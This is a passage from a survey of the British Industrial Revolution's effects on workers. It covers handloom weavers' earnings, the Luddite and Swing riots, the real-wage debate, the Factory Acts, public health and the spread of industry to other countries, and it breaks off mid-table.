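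Allen argues that the weavers' prosperity made the power loom worth developing. He calculated from a model mill that, at the high wages of 1800 to 1817, a power loom with the yarn-preparing machine could make cloth more cheaply than hand weavers at only 33 shuttle crossings a minute. If weavers had earned no more relative to building labourers than they had around 1770, the loom would have needed about 70, a speed that engineers did not reach until around 1820. High wages probably brought the power loom forward, but Allen's suggestion that it might never have been invented without them seems too strong, since inventors had other reasons to keep trying.

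### The collapse in earnings

Weavers' earnings fell by 59 per cent between 1806 and 1820. Prices rose slightly over the longer period, and Acemoglu and Johnson estimate that by 1820 real earnings were about a quarter of their level in the best years. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income could buy, and averaged the four amounts. The average fell from 281 lb in 1797 to 1804 to 103 lb in 1818 to 1825. The weavers who gave evidence had reason to exaggerate because they wanted help from Parliament, but the Hammonds found that unsympathetic witnesses described the same decline.

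Most of this fall had happened by 1820, when power looms wove only 10 per cent of cotton cloth, up from 1 per cent in 1812. These dates fit badly with Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation that the power loom caused the fall. The number of handloom weavers grew by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820. The trade was easy to learn and had attracted more people than it could support at the old rates, which probably explains much of the early fall. The power loom then made a recovery impossible. By the mid-1830s its average speed had risen to about 100 shuttle crossings a minute.

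In 1806, handloom weavers earned twice as much as cotton workers in factories. By 1820, the factory workers earned a quarter more than the weavers, even though factory pay was about the same as in 1806, at just over 120 pence a week.

### Why weavers stayed

Many people stayed in hand weaving long after it had stopped paying. The historian David Landes attributed this to the obstinacy of men who would not give up their independence for better pay in a factory. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class*, was more sympathetic. At home, children wound bobbins, the wife took a turn at the loom, and the family could talk or sing and eat when they chose. A weaver who entered a mill gave up control over his day and lost standing among his neighbours.

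Acemoglu and Johnson accept that independence mattered but put more weight on the shortage of other jobs. In 1820 factories employed about 11,000 people in weaving, while 240,000 worked at handlooms. Mill owners preferred women and children, whom they could pay less and control more easily. Cotton spinning already ran on machines, no other industry near Lancashire was booming, and enclosure had probably made it harder to go back to the land. Mill owners in some districts also agreed not to hire people who had left another employer.

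This explanation fits the numbers, at least for the early years. Factories then had only one weaving job for every twenty-two handloom weavers, so most weavers could not have moved to a factory even if they had been willing to give up their independence. Factory work expanded greatly from the 1820s, and the number of handloom weavers fell by two-thirds in the ten years after 1835. If pride in their independence had been the main obstacle, we would expect a slower decline.

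Low pay also kept the handloom in use. An older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, points out that employers saved hardly anything by using machines for cheap cloth because hand-weavers worked for so little. Allen found the same in Ulster's linen trade. Power looms needed only minor changes to weave linen, but Irish manufacturers still used handlooms in the 1840s because labour was cheap. They began installing power looms after the Famine, when deaths and emigration pushed up wages. The slow decline of hand weaving in England is therefore poor evidence that weavers were adjusting comfortably, since they kept their work for another decade or two partly by accepting wages that barely fed them.

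### Luddites and threshing machines

Workers also tried to slow the spread of machines by attacking them. In March 1811, with food prices rising and Britain at war with Napoleon, troops broke up a crowd in Nottingham that was demanding more work and better wages. Attacks on textile machinery spread from there and continued at intervals until 1816. The attackers called themselves Luddites, after a mythical leader named Ned Ludd. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and some Luddites were shot dead in 1812 and 1813, according to Mind Matters (2019). Workers' grievances outlasted the repression, and the number of power looms still rose nearly sixfold between 1813 and 1820.

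The weavers had few lawful ways to defend themselves. Workers had no legal right to bargain collectively, and fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. In August 1819 soldiers in Manchester attacked a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people demanding political reform, many of them driven by the distress in weaving. That same year the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He withdrew that opinion in a chapter he added to his *Principles* in 1821. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' situation influenced him, although nobody has found direct proof.

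Farm workers in the south and east rioted on a much larger scale in 1830. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine multiplied a worker's output by about five, and a water-driven one by about ten. Andrew Meikle had invented the machine in 1786, but it spread slowly until it became cheaper and more reliable after 1810. The riots, named after a fictitious Captain Swing, began in Kent in August 1830 and included more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The army suppressed the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

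Historians had long blamed the riots on threshing machines, bad harvests, enclosure and the state of poor relief. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to isolate the machines' effect. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, added machines listed in official farming surveys, and compared the locations with riot records for 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes without a known machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with one.

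That difference might have another cause, so Caprettini and Voth used soil to isolate differences in machine adoption that were unrelated to how prone a parish was to unrest. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil therefore had fewer machines for reasons that long predated the riots. They also had fewer riots from 1830 to 1832, though they had not been calmer before. By this method, they estimated that one additional machine led to about 6.5 more riots.

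The direction of this result is more believable than its size. A simple comparison, with controls for population and location, gives fewer than 0.4 extra riots per machine. Newspaper advertisements missed most machines, which lowers this estimate. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a threshing machine, only 36 had an advertisement for one. The soil method corrects for this, but it works only if soil affected riots through the machines alone. Wheat parishes may, for example, also have differed in how much winter work they offered. Still, the riots appeared where the machines had spread, and the rioters broke the machines, so the connection is unlikely to be a coincidence.

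Caprettini and Voth also divided the parishes by distance from manufacturing towns. In the nearer half, the association between machines and riots was only about a third as strong, probably because labourers there could leave for other work. Caprettini and Voth call this evidence tentative because the soil method doesn't work well on half the sample. The result closely fits Polanyi's argument about two rates, since the same machine did less harm where people could find new work faster.

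An earlier draft, *Rage Against the Machines*, also reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas where there had been riots. The published article does not repeat this claim. If it's right, the rioters did gain some time, but they suffered terribly for it.

### Engels' pause

Spinners, weavers and threshers were a large group, but other workers might have gained enough to outweigh their losses. In 2009, however, Robert Allen argued that British workers in general waited a long time for any benefit. He called the early nineteenth century "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of wage earners. In the usually quoted version of his argument, output per worker grew by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew by only 12 per cent.

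Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, traced these numbers to their sources. The 12 per cent comes from Charles Feinstein's 1998 wage series. Allen combined Feinstein's money wages with his own cost-of-living index, which gives 18 per cent. Crafts also found that Allen's method, correctly applied, gives 39 per cent for output per worker, and the newer output figures of Broadberry and colleagues agree. Gregory Clark in 2010, and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf in 2019, published series in which wages grow much faster.

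| Series | Growth from 1780 to 1840, % |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, as Allen published it | 46 |
| Output per worker, as Crafts corrected it | 39 |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12 |
| Real wages, Feinstein's money wages with Allen's prices | 18 |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35 |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5 |

Clark's figures show wages growing faster than output per worker, with no pause, while Humphries and Weisdorf's show wages nearly keeping up. The estimates differ on both what people earned and what they paid for food, rent and clothing. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's prices and consider the dispute over prices settled for now, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the wage data of Allen's rivals. Slow growth in living standards looks more likely than fast growth, but the 12 per cent figure, if quoted alone, gives only the most pessimistic of four estimates.

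Crafts's main objection was to the idea that labour's share of national income fell. If *w* is the money wage, *L* the number of workers, *p* the price of what the economy produces and *Y* the quantity it produces, then

labour's share = wL / pY = (w/p) / (Y/L)

Labour's share of income depends on whether wages, measured against the prices of the goods workers make, keep up with output per worker, while living standards depend on wages measured against the prices of the goods workers buy. In Britain, wages grew more slowly by the second measure because cotton cloth and other exports became much cheaper, but clothing was a small part of workers' spending. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker grew by 43.9 per cent, wages measured against output prices by 39.8 per cent, and wages measured against the cost of living by 27.1 per cent.

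Allen estimated that labour's share of income fell from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 44.4 per cent in 1860. Crafts starts from the same figure in 1800 but estimates that it rose to 60.2 per cent. The share going to owners of capital grew, but landowners' share fell by a similar amount. Crafts is probably right that labour's share did not fall sharply, because most other estimates, including those Allen published in 2019, also show no large fall.

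Even in Crafts's account, average real earnings in 1820, after fifty years of industrial revolution, were only 11.6 per cent higher than in 1770. He considers this a fairly good result, because population growth as fast as Britain's would have cut wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries. He attributes the slow wage growth mainly to slow productivity growth. For displaced workers, this was a drawback of the gradual national change that people often credit with protecting them. A faster-growing economy might have offered them more new work.

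Averages also hide differences between trades. By the mid-nineteenth century, on Allen's figures, a building labourer in Lancashire earned three to four times as much as a handloom weaver, although the two had earned similar amounts around 1770. And a wage index measures only what people in work earn, so it leaves out the income a family lost when a wife could no longer earn money by spinning.

### Adaptation within a lifetime and after it

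Weavers who had entered the trade in the good years adapted mainly by working more and living on less. Later accounts describe a four-day week before 1800 and a six-day week of fourteen- to sixteen-hour days by the 1830s. The four-day week may be somewhat idealized, but the increase in hours was probably large. By 1830, when a man who had started weaving at twenty in 1805 was forty-five, the trade paid about a quarter of what it had when he began.

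Young people were slow to stop entering the trade. If weavers worked for forty years on average, about 30 per cent of them would have retired between 1820 and 1832. The number of weavers fell by only 5 per cent, so tens of thousands of new ones must have started while earnings were at their worst. Some were Irish immigrants, and weavers in the west of Scotland felt their competition severely. Others were probably weavers' children, who had helped at the loom since they were small and whose families needed their work more as piece rates fell.

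Hand weaving took forty years to go from its peak to almost nothing, but after 1835 it shrank much faster than retirement could explain. The trade lost about 128,000 of its 188,000 workers in ten years, and retirement alone would have removed only about 47,000. Most of the rest must have left in the middle of their working lives or died. These counts are rough, and other estimates for the early 1830s range up to 250,000 workers, which would make the later fall steeper.

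Weavers' families adapted more successfully than the weavers did. Women and children made up most of the early factory workforce, so a weaver's daughter could often get a job at a power loom when her father could not. Other new work also appeared, and the number of lower-middle-class families rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, or from 8.6 to 15.4 per cent of all families. Some weavers' grandchildren could become clerks or shopkeepers, though few ageing weavers are likely to have done so.

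Joel Mokyr and two co-authors, quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson, write that many estimates imply wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the gains in productivity. In the old spinning districts, the next generation of women often did not benefit either. In 1834 parishes there described women as having little or no work, and most of these women were too young to have spun for a living in 1770. Schneider notes that women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s, and he thinks the loss of spinning was probably an important reason.

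## Factory law, sanitation and schooling in Britain: how long institutions took to respond

Many families that lost work in hand spinning or hand weaving sent their children into the mills, often in towns with hardly any sewers. Parliament and local authorities eventually dealt with both problems. The institutional lag, the time between when a harm appears and when a rule or body effectively reduces it, was about fifty years for child labour in textile mills and about forty for urban sanitation. A faster industrial revolution would have left workers even less protected if people needed those years to work out what to do, but a slower one would not have helped much if the people in power simply refused to act.

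### Five Factory Acts

The first cotton mills stood on remote streams, where workers were scarce. Parishes had orphans and poor children to support and were glad to send them to the mills as unpaid apprentices. UK Parliament's *Early factory legislation* puts the number of these apprentices in cotton mills at about 20,000 in 1800. In 1784, after an outbreak of fever near Manchester, the physician Thomas Percival and the local magistrates proposed limits on children's work. Parliament passed its first Factory Act in 1802, eighteen years later.

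| Act | Whom it covered | Main limits | Who enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Apprentices in cotton and woollen mills | 12 hours a day; no night work; daily lessons for the first four years | Unpaid visitors appointed by magistrates |
| 1819 | Children in cotton mills | No work under 9; 12 hours a day under 16 | Magistrates |
| 1833 | Under-18s in most powered textile mills | No work under 9, except in silk; 9 hours a day and 48 a week under 13; 12 a day and 69 a week from 13 to 17 | Four paid inspectors |
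| 1844 | Children, young people and women in textile mills | 6½ hours a day from 8 to 12, plus 3 hours of school; 12 hours for women and young people; fences around dangerous machinery | Inspectors |
| 1847 | Women, and young people from 13 to 17 | 10 hours a day | Inspectors |

The Factory Act 1802 set fines of only £2 to £5 and relied on two visitors in each district, normally a magistrate and a clergyman. According to Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, many counties appointed visitors at first but later stopped, and the visitors rarely reported anything. Most mill-owners stopped registering their mills, though Sir Robert Peel, the mill-owner and MP who had promoted the Act, was one of the few who continued.

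Better inspection would not have made the Health and Morals of Apprentices Act of 1802 effective, because apprentice labour was already going out of use. *A History of Factory Legislation* (Hutchins and Harrison, 1911) explains that steam engines allowed owners to build in towns, where they could hire children directly from their parents. These children were not apprentices, so the Act's limit on hours did not apply to them.

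In 1815 Robert Owen, who managed the New Lanark mills in Scotland, drafted a much stronger bill. It would have covered all textile mills with twenty or more workers, banned work by children under ten, limited everyone under eighteen to ten and a half hours a day, and created paid inspectors. Owen had already shortened the day in his own mills from fourteen hours to twelve, including meals, and he told a parliamentary committee that the small loss of output was disappearing as people worked more attentively. Other manufacturers replied that shorter hours would drive the trade abroad and that children with free time would take to vice. Peel's committee spent two sessions on whether fourteen or fifteen hours a day in a hot mill harmed small children. The Act of 1819 kept a weaker form of the age limit and left out the inspectors.

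Parliament amended the law in 1825 and 1831, barring mill-owners and their fathers, sons and (from 1831) brothers from sitting as magistrates in factory cases. But nobody from outside had a right to enter a mill, so the authorities depended on workers to report offences. An informer could receive half of a fine of £10 to £20, but would probably lose his job and fail to find another in the district. Many workers also had their own reasons to keep quiet. In seventy Lancashire mills, adult operatives, not the mill-owner, employed about half of the workers under eighteen. A spinner with three young assistants could run his machine for an extra hour or more by sending them out one at a time while the other two kept working.

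Competition made it hard for individual owners to treat their workers better. The Leeds surgeon Charles Turner Thackrah, whom Hutchins and Harrison quote, described how meal breaks had shrunk. One manufacturer with urgent orders asked his workers to return from dinner five minutes early. Other mills copied him, the five minutes became ten, and soon no owner could restore the full hour without losing business. Thackrah concluded that only a law could reverse this.

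### What the inspectors changed

By 1833 a campaign for a ten-hour day had become too strong to ignore. Manufacturers disliked the evidence that the MP Michael Sadler had collected for it and demanded a new inquiry. The resulting royal commission took about two months to report that the existing law was "almost entirely inoperative" and to recommend inspectors. The idea of inspectors came mainly from manufacturers who already worked shorter hours and wanted to hold their competitors to the same standard.

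The *Factories Act 1833* allowed inspectors to enter a working mill at any time, question people under oath, make binding rules and try offenders themselves. They also had to report every year so that Parliament would learn of problems. But UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act* notes that four inspectors had to cover 4,000 mills. The Act provided for assistants, but barred them from any room where manufacturing took place. Britain had no general register of births, so surgeons certified a child's age from its strength and appearance.

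Lord Ashley, who led the campaign in Parliament, said the inspectors had nevertheless won convictions against one mill-owner in eleven by 1835, according to *Factory Act Legislation*, an older history. He thought the number would have been higher if fewer magistrates had had ties to the trade.

The Act of 1844 dealt with several of these problems by requiring appointed surgeons to certify ages and limiting children to half a day's work, which made it harder to keep them at the machines from morning to night. Parliament also lowered the minimum age from nine to eight. After the Act of 1847, mill-owners found a new way around the limits on hours. They staggered the shifts and breaks of different workers so that, in the words of an official report of 1849 quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*, "you never have one complete set of hands working together". Inspectors could then hardly prove that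 anyone had worked too long. Further Acts in 1850 and 1853 therefore fixed a common working day from six to six, with an hour and a half for meals. This raised the limit from ten hours to ten and a half, but inspectors could enforce it.

Factory law reached other industries later. According to UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation*, Parliament extended the law to factories in general with fifty or more workers in 1867 and raised the minimum age to eleven in 1891. In a preface to Hutchins and Harrison's book, the reformer Sidney Webb compared the London clothing and cheap furniture trades of 1910 with Lancashire cotton in 1802.

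### Whether the law or the machines reduced child labour

Some economic historians doubt that these laws mattered much. Clark Nardinelli argued in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) that inspectors did not begin enforcing the 1833 Act until after the factory census of 1835, so the law could not explain any earlier decline in child labour. He thought better machines reduced employers' demand for children, while rising incomes meant fewer parents had to send them to work. In 1835 the proportion of children was at least 50 per cent higher in water-powered mills than in steam-powered ones, which suggests that the move to steam reduced it. Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, also finds an early decline, but argues that the first mills relied on children because adults without factory experience were not very productive there, and that mills needed fewer children once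 the industry had trained a generation of adults.

Nardinelli's own figures suggest the law mattered more than he allowed. Children under 13 fell from 15.9 per cent of textile factory workers in 1835 to 7.9 per cent in 1838, and their number fell from 56,000 to 33,000. Machines and incomes rarely change enough in three years to explain so large a fall. It came just as inspectors began to enforce the Act and as the nine-hour limit, which Parliament had phased in by age, reached twelve-year-olds. Either the law reduced child labour or mill-owners became better at concealing it.

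*Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) argues that the official figures missed many working children. It checks the names of half-time child workers in the records of two large cotton firms, Quarry Bank in Cheshire and the Strutt mills in Derbyshire, against the 1851 census, which recorded only two-thirds of them as working. Correcting the cotton figures for this gap gives about 58,000 children under 13 working in textiles in 1851, slightly more than Nardinelli's figure for 1835. If the census missed the same share in the other textile trades, the number was 72,000.

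This comparison is weaker than it looks because the census counted people who made textiles at home, while the inspectors counted only factory workers. Textile factories also employed far more people in 1851 than in 1835, so the proportion of children could have fallen even if their number did not. The firms' records are more convincing, though both firms were unusually large. At the Strutt mills, children under 13 made up 17.9 per cent of the workforce in 1838, 22.0 per cent in 1841 and 11.5 per cent in 1844, and their number then stayed roughly stable until 1860.

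These records also suggest that better machines did not simply replace children. Quarry Bank was technologically advanced, and in 1851 it employed no children at its improved spinning frames, but it employed 36 elsewhere to prepare cotton, wind yarn and help at the spinning mules. Large firms could also more easily afford the schools and double shifts that the law required.

Jane Humphries doubts the early decline on other grounds. In *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution* (Humphries, 2000), she questioned how well Nardinelli's model of individual choice described decisions to send young children into the mills. In *Childhood and child labour in the British industrial revolution* (Humphries, 2012), she used working men's autobiographies and found that child labour surged in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, in old trades as well as in factories. This evidence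 covers the whole economy, so it is compatible with a falling share of children in cotton mills.

Later figures fit neither explanation well. The economic historian Carolyn Tuttle cites a series in which children under 13 rose from 4.6 per cent of textile factory workers in 1850 to 10.4 per cent in 1869, while machines were improving and inspectors were at work. The law allowed children to work half-time, and employers hired them on those terms. Compulsory schooling probably did more to end the practice than machinery or inspection did.

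The laws had a clearer effect on children's hours than on the number of children working. From 1825 a nine-year-old in a cotton mill could legally work 69 hours a week. After 1844 the limit was 6½ hours a day, or 39 a week. Even if as many children worked in 1851 as in 1835, and some mill-owners exceeded the limit, children in 1851 probably spent far less time in the mill.

### Death in the towns

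The Factory Acts could not protect children from contaminated water. In the early nineteenth century, towns grew much faster than their drainage, and families shared privies and wells, with the privies often leaking into the wells. Szreter and Mooney (1998), in *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate*, estimated that life expectancy at birth in the largest provincial towns fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s, when the national figure was about 41. Life expectancy in these towns did not rise clearly above its 1820s level until the 1870s.

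Simon Szreter argues that rapid growth disrupts the places where it happens. It brings in strangers, overwhelms local government and creates new wealth whose owners do not want to pay for drains for other people. In his account, this disruption leads to deprivation, disease and death unless there is a political response. Growth provides money for measures such as sewers, but doesn't ensure that anyone spends it on them.

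Romola Davenport disputes the evidence for a special crisis in industrial towns. In *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (2020), she found that mortality rose widely in the second quarter of the century. In *Nineteenth-century mortality trends*, a later reply to Szreter and Mooney, she argued that there was no robust evidence of a major fall in urban life expectancy. Deaths in early childhood increased in the countryside as well as in towns, and a more virulent form of scarlet fever was an important cause.

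If Davenport is right, the speed of urban growth explains less of the rise in deaths than Szreter supposed, because scarlet fever could spread in villages whether or not they were growing quickly. But her objection concerns how death rates changed over time. Large towns still had a much lower life expectancy than the country as a whole, and this remained true for decades after officials had described the problem.

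The best-known description came in 1842 from Edwin Chadwick, the secretary of the Poor Law Commission. His *Report on the Sanitary Condition of the Labouring Population* gave the average age at death for labourers and their families as 17 in Manchester and 38 in rural Rutland. Average age at death is a poor measure of life expectancy, because a town with many young children will have many young deaths, but the gap was too large to be explained by the ages of the two populations alone. Chadwick believed, wrongly, that bad smells caused disease, but the remedy he proposed, piped water and drains that carried sewage away, was largely right. He also argued that prevention would save ratepayers money, since the death of a working man often left his family on poor relief.

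The Public Health Act of 1848 set up a General Board of Health and allowed towns to create local boards. A tenth of the ratepayers could ask for one, and the central board could impose one where more than 23 people in every thousand died each year. Many towns did little. Parliament abolished the General Board in 1858 after years of complaints about cost and interference from London. Only the Public Health Act of 1875 gave local authorities across the country clear duties to provide sewers and oversee the water supply.

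The national death rate stayed at about 22 per thousand from the 1840s to the 1860s and then fell below 20 in the 1880s. Infant mortality did not begin its lasting decline until about 1900. These dates suggest that the Public Health Act of 1848 achieved little by itself. Historians still disagree about how much of the fall in the national death rate was due to sanitation. In 1976 Thomas McKeown credited better nutrition, because most of the decline was in deaths from airborne diseases, which sewers do not prevent. Szreter and others replied that he had underestimated public health measures.

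### The poor law as a cushion

Britain did have one institution that could respond to lost work at once. Since the end of the sixteenth century, the law had required every parish in England to tax property and support its own poor. Overseers gave out money, bread, clothes or work, and from the 1790s many southern parishes topped up low wages according to the price of bread and the size of the family. Spending on poor relief reached nearly £8 million in 1818. A family that lost its income from spinning could therefore apply for help without waiting for Parliament to recognise a new problem.

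Poor relief came with restrictions that made adjustment harder. People had a claim only on the parish where they had legal settlement, so a labourer who left to look for work risked being sent back if he didn't find any. Parishes also wanted to keep costs down, which is why they had sent so many orphans to the mills.

In 1834 Parliament reformed poor relief. The royal commission behind the reform had found through its questionnaire that many parishes had no work for women, but its members blamed much of the poverty on relief itself. The new law grouped parishes into unions under a central commission and aimed to help able-bodied people only inside workhouses. Conditions there had to be worse than those of the poorest independent labourer, to discourage anyone who could manage without help. Spending on relief fell by about a third within three years.

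After the 1834 Poor Law reform, many poor law unions continued to pay relief outside the workhouse, especially in the industrial north, where no workhouse could hold everyone who lost work in a slump. But after half a century of experience with machines, Parliament had made relief harder to get, a year before the handloom weavers' trade entered its steepest decline. Polanyi regarded the reform as the beginning of a competitive national labour market. It was certainly a response to change, so giving institutions more time to respond does not always lead to more protection.

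### How long each step took

The table below gives rough lags for five British institutions. The starting dates are the most arbitrary part, since somebody had usually complained earlier.

| Institution | Sign of the problem | First national step | Broadly effective step | Lag, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child labour in textile mills | 1784: Manchester magistrates propose limits | 1802: first Factory Act | 1836: inspectors enforce limits up to age 13 | 52 |
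| Urban sanitation | 1832: cholera epidemic | 1848: Public Health Act | 1875: duties for local authorities | 43 |
| Schooling | 1802: Parliament requires lessons for mill apprentices | 1833: first grant for school buildings | 1880: compulsory attendance to age 10 | 78 |
| The vote for working men | 1819: mass meeting in Manchester | 1832: vote for more of the middle class | 1867: vote for many urban workers (rural workers in 1884) | 48 |
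| Trade unions | 1799: Parliament bans them | 1824: repeal, restricted in 1825 | 1871–1875: legal status and the right to picket peacefully | 76 |

Factory law and public health developed in similar steps. Somebody noticed a harm, somebody else measured it, campaigners took it up, Parliament passed a law, people evaded or ignored it, and Parliament revised it. Some steps could be quick. The royal commission of 1833 investigated the factories in two months. Campaigns took longer. The campaign for a ten-hour day began in earnest in 1830, and Parliament did not pass the Act until 1847.

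Failed enforcement caused much of the delay, and some of it was hard to avoid, because nobody could study how mill-owners would evade a limit on hours until there was one. But Parliament could learn from failure only if someone reported it. The Act of 1802 had been failing for about seventeen years before a Lords committee documented it. After 1833 the inspectors' reports described each new method of evasion, and Parliament revised the law four times between 1844 and 1853.

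Measurement also depended on civil registration of births and deaths, which began in England and Wales in 1837. Registration let officials compare death rates between towns, and Chadwick relied on this data for his report. Once the first registered children were old enough to work, officials could also check their ages against birth records.

### Time or power

The main objection to crediting slow change with these reforms is that the people in power caused the delay. On this view, Britain needed fifty years to overcome those who profited from children's long working hours, not to discover that the hours were harmful.

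The history of the inspectors supports this. Owen proposed paid inspectors in 1815, after unpaid visitors had failed for thirteen years, but Parliament did not create them until 1833. Legislators learned little about paid inspection in those eighteen years, because nobody tried it. Manufacturers opposed the idea, and most of the people it would have helped had no vote. Webb similarly defended the piecemeal progress of factory law because he thought the nineteenth-century House of Commons would have accepted nothing else, not because he thought gradual reform was wiser.

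The factory laws passed before the workers they protected had much political power. The Reform Act of 1832 gave more votes to the middle class, and the Parliament elected under it passed both the Factory Act and the new poor law. Working men still had hardly any votes in 1847, and women and children had none. Workers needed powerful allies to get reform, and they found them because powerful people disagreed with one another. Large manufacturers wanted to restrain smaller ones, and many Tory landowners sympathised with the factory children and disliked the manufacturers.

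The vote seems to have mattered more in the towns. Szreter argues that small property owners, who paid the local taxes, dominated many councils in the middle of the century and voted against expensive sewers. Reforms in the late 1860s gave many working-class householders a vote, and councils then became more willing to borrow and build. Birmingham, for example, bought the local gas and water companies in the 1870s under its mayor, Joseph Chamberlain. Prosperity and cheaper credit probably helped too.

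The objection is therefore right about most of the delay before 1833, but it doesn't explain all of the delay afterwards. Even if Parliament had adopted Owen's bill in full, it would have faced false ages and staggered shifts, and needed several rounds of revision, each lasting a year or more. Sewers also take years to build, even with political support. If political resistance had been weaker, Britain might have had effective factory laws within ten or twenty years of the first mills, but hardly within two years.

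## The spread of industry to other countries, with Japan as the main example

Britain had to work out its machines and its factory laws by trial and error. Latecomers, the countries that industrialised by adopting methods developed elsewhere, could copy both. Some grew faster than Britain once they had started, but many waited a century or more to start. This suggests that most of Britain's delays did not come from the need to invent things, because latecomers should otherwise have caught up soon after they saw a working mill.

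### From Britain to Europe, America and Asia

Textile machinery spread from Britain to other countries before 1800. In 1784 the merchant Johann Gottfried Brügelmann opened a water-powered cotton mill near Düsseldorf and called it Cromford, after the Derbyshire village where Richard Arkwright had built his. Samuel Slater, who had trained at the Strutt mills in Derbyshire, had a spinning mill running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. In 1799 the Lancashire mechanic William Cockerill began building wool-spinning machines at Verviers, in what is now Belgium, and his son John later made engines and locomotives for much of the continent.

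| Country | First powered cotton-spinning mill | First public steam railway |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1771 | 1825 |
| France | 1780s | about 1830 |
| German states | 1784 | 1835 |
| United States | 1790 | 1830 |
| Belgium | about 1800 | 1835 |
| India | 1856 | 1853 |
| Japan | 1867 | 1872 |
| China | 1890 | 1876 (dismantled 1877) |

A country could have its first mill before it had an industrial economy. Belgium, which had coal and iron close together, was the first country on the continent to industrialise broadly, in the 1820s and 1830s. France had hundreds of mechanised cotton mills by 1806 but changed more gradually and stayed largely rural. The German states taxed one another's goods until most of them formed a customs union in 1834, and their heavy industry boomed from the 1850s. American cotton mills multiplied after 1815, and American heavy industry grew fastest after the Civil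 War. Sweden, northern Italy and Russia followed mainly in the last decades of the century.

### What held the machines back

Parliament tried to keep the technology in Britain. An Act of 1719 punished anyone who recruited skilled workers for foreign employers, and later Acts banned the export of textile machinery. Slater left in 1789 without telling people his trade, and he rebuilt Arkwright's machines largely from memory. The bans probably made copying slower and more expensive, but they didn't prevent it. Parliament lifted the restrictions on workers in 1824 and on machinery in 1843, so they can't explain later delays. From then on, British firms equipped mills for almost any foreigner who could pay.

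A buyer still needed people who could set up, adjust and repair the machines. Much of what these people knew was practical skill that had not been written down. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) gives the example of a master spinner who could not have described every movement of his hands because he was unaware of some of them. Foreign mill-owners therefore hired British mechanics and foremen, who taught local workers on the job. This was slow, and it only worked where someone could afford the foremen.

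Robert Allen argued that the machines weren't profitable in many countries. Labour was expensive in Britain and coal was cheap, so a machine that saved labour was worth more there than elsewhere. He calculated that one of Arkwright's mills would have earned about 40 per cent a year on its cost in Britain in the 1780s, 9 per cent in France and less than 1 per cent in India, while investors wanted about 15 per cent. On this view, French and Indian merchants understood the new mills but ignored them because the returns were too low. British engineers eventually supplied better machines, including steam engines that used less coal and could be profitable even where coal was expensive.

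Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider object that British hand spinners, whose work these mills replaced, earned very little. The early mills ran on water power, so cheap coal doesn't explain them. Allen's explanation is more convincing for steam power.

### How long technologies took to arrive

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. They studied 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted the technologies 45 years after their invention.

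Nobody recorded the first use of every technology in every country, so Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn inferred the date from the way its use grew afterwards. An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, sets out the method and gives a slightly higher average of 47 years. Leaving out the terms that adjust for national income, the equation is roughly:

log of use = a + b × year + c × ln(year − year of invention − D)

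D is the adoption lag, so the last bracket contains the number of years since adoption. The logarithm of that number rises by 0.69 between the first year and the second, but by only 0.02 between the fiftieth and the fifty-first. A country whose use of steamships is growing fast, but at a sharply slowing rate, has probably adopted them recently, while a country on a nearly straight line adopted them long ago. Comin and Hobijn took b and c from American data, which they trusted most, and found the values of a and D that best fitted each of the other countries.

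For steam and motor ships, which date from an American patent of 1788, this method gives adoption in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. These dates are estimates and can differ from first use. Japanese companies ran steamships in the 1870s, but the curve fits Japan badly because the country lost most of its merchant fleet in the Second World War. Comin and Hobijn discarded almost a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data, because the estimated adoption date was more than ten years before the invention. The averages are more trustworthy than the date for any one country.

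For each decade later that a technology was invented, the average lag between its invention and its adoption was 4.3 years shorter. Railways and steamships took about a century to reach half of the countries studied, while personal computers and the internet took less than fifteen years. The data ended in 2003, so the averages leave out the long lags of countries that adopted the newest technologies after that, which exaggerates the fall. But lags fell at almost the same rate among technologies invented before 1950, which the cutoff affects much less, so the trend began long before computers.

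### Early arrival and shallow use

India had a powered cotton mill and a railway before Japan did, yet Japan industrialised first. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) explains cases like this by separating when a technology arrives from how intensively a country then uses it. In the equation above, later arrival changes *D* and moves the curve to the right, while less intensive use lowers *a* and moves the curve down.

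The study covers 25 technologies in 139 countries. The last column of the table compares the average country's use of a technology with the Western average, after adjusting for income.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag, years | Intensity of use, Western average = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
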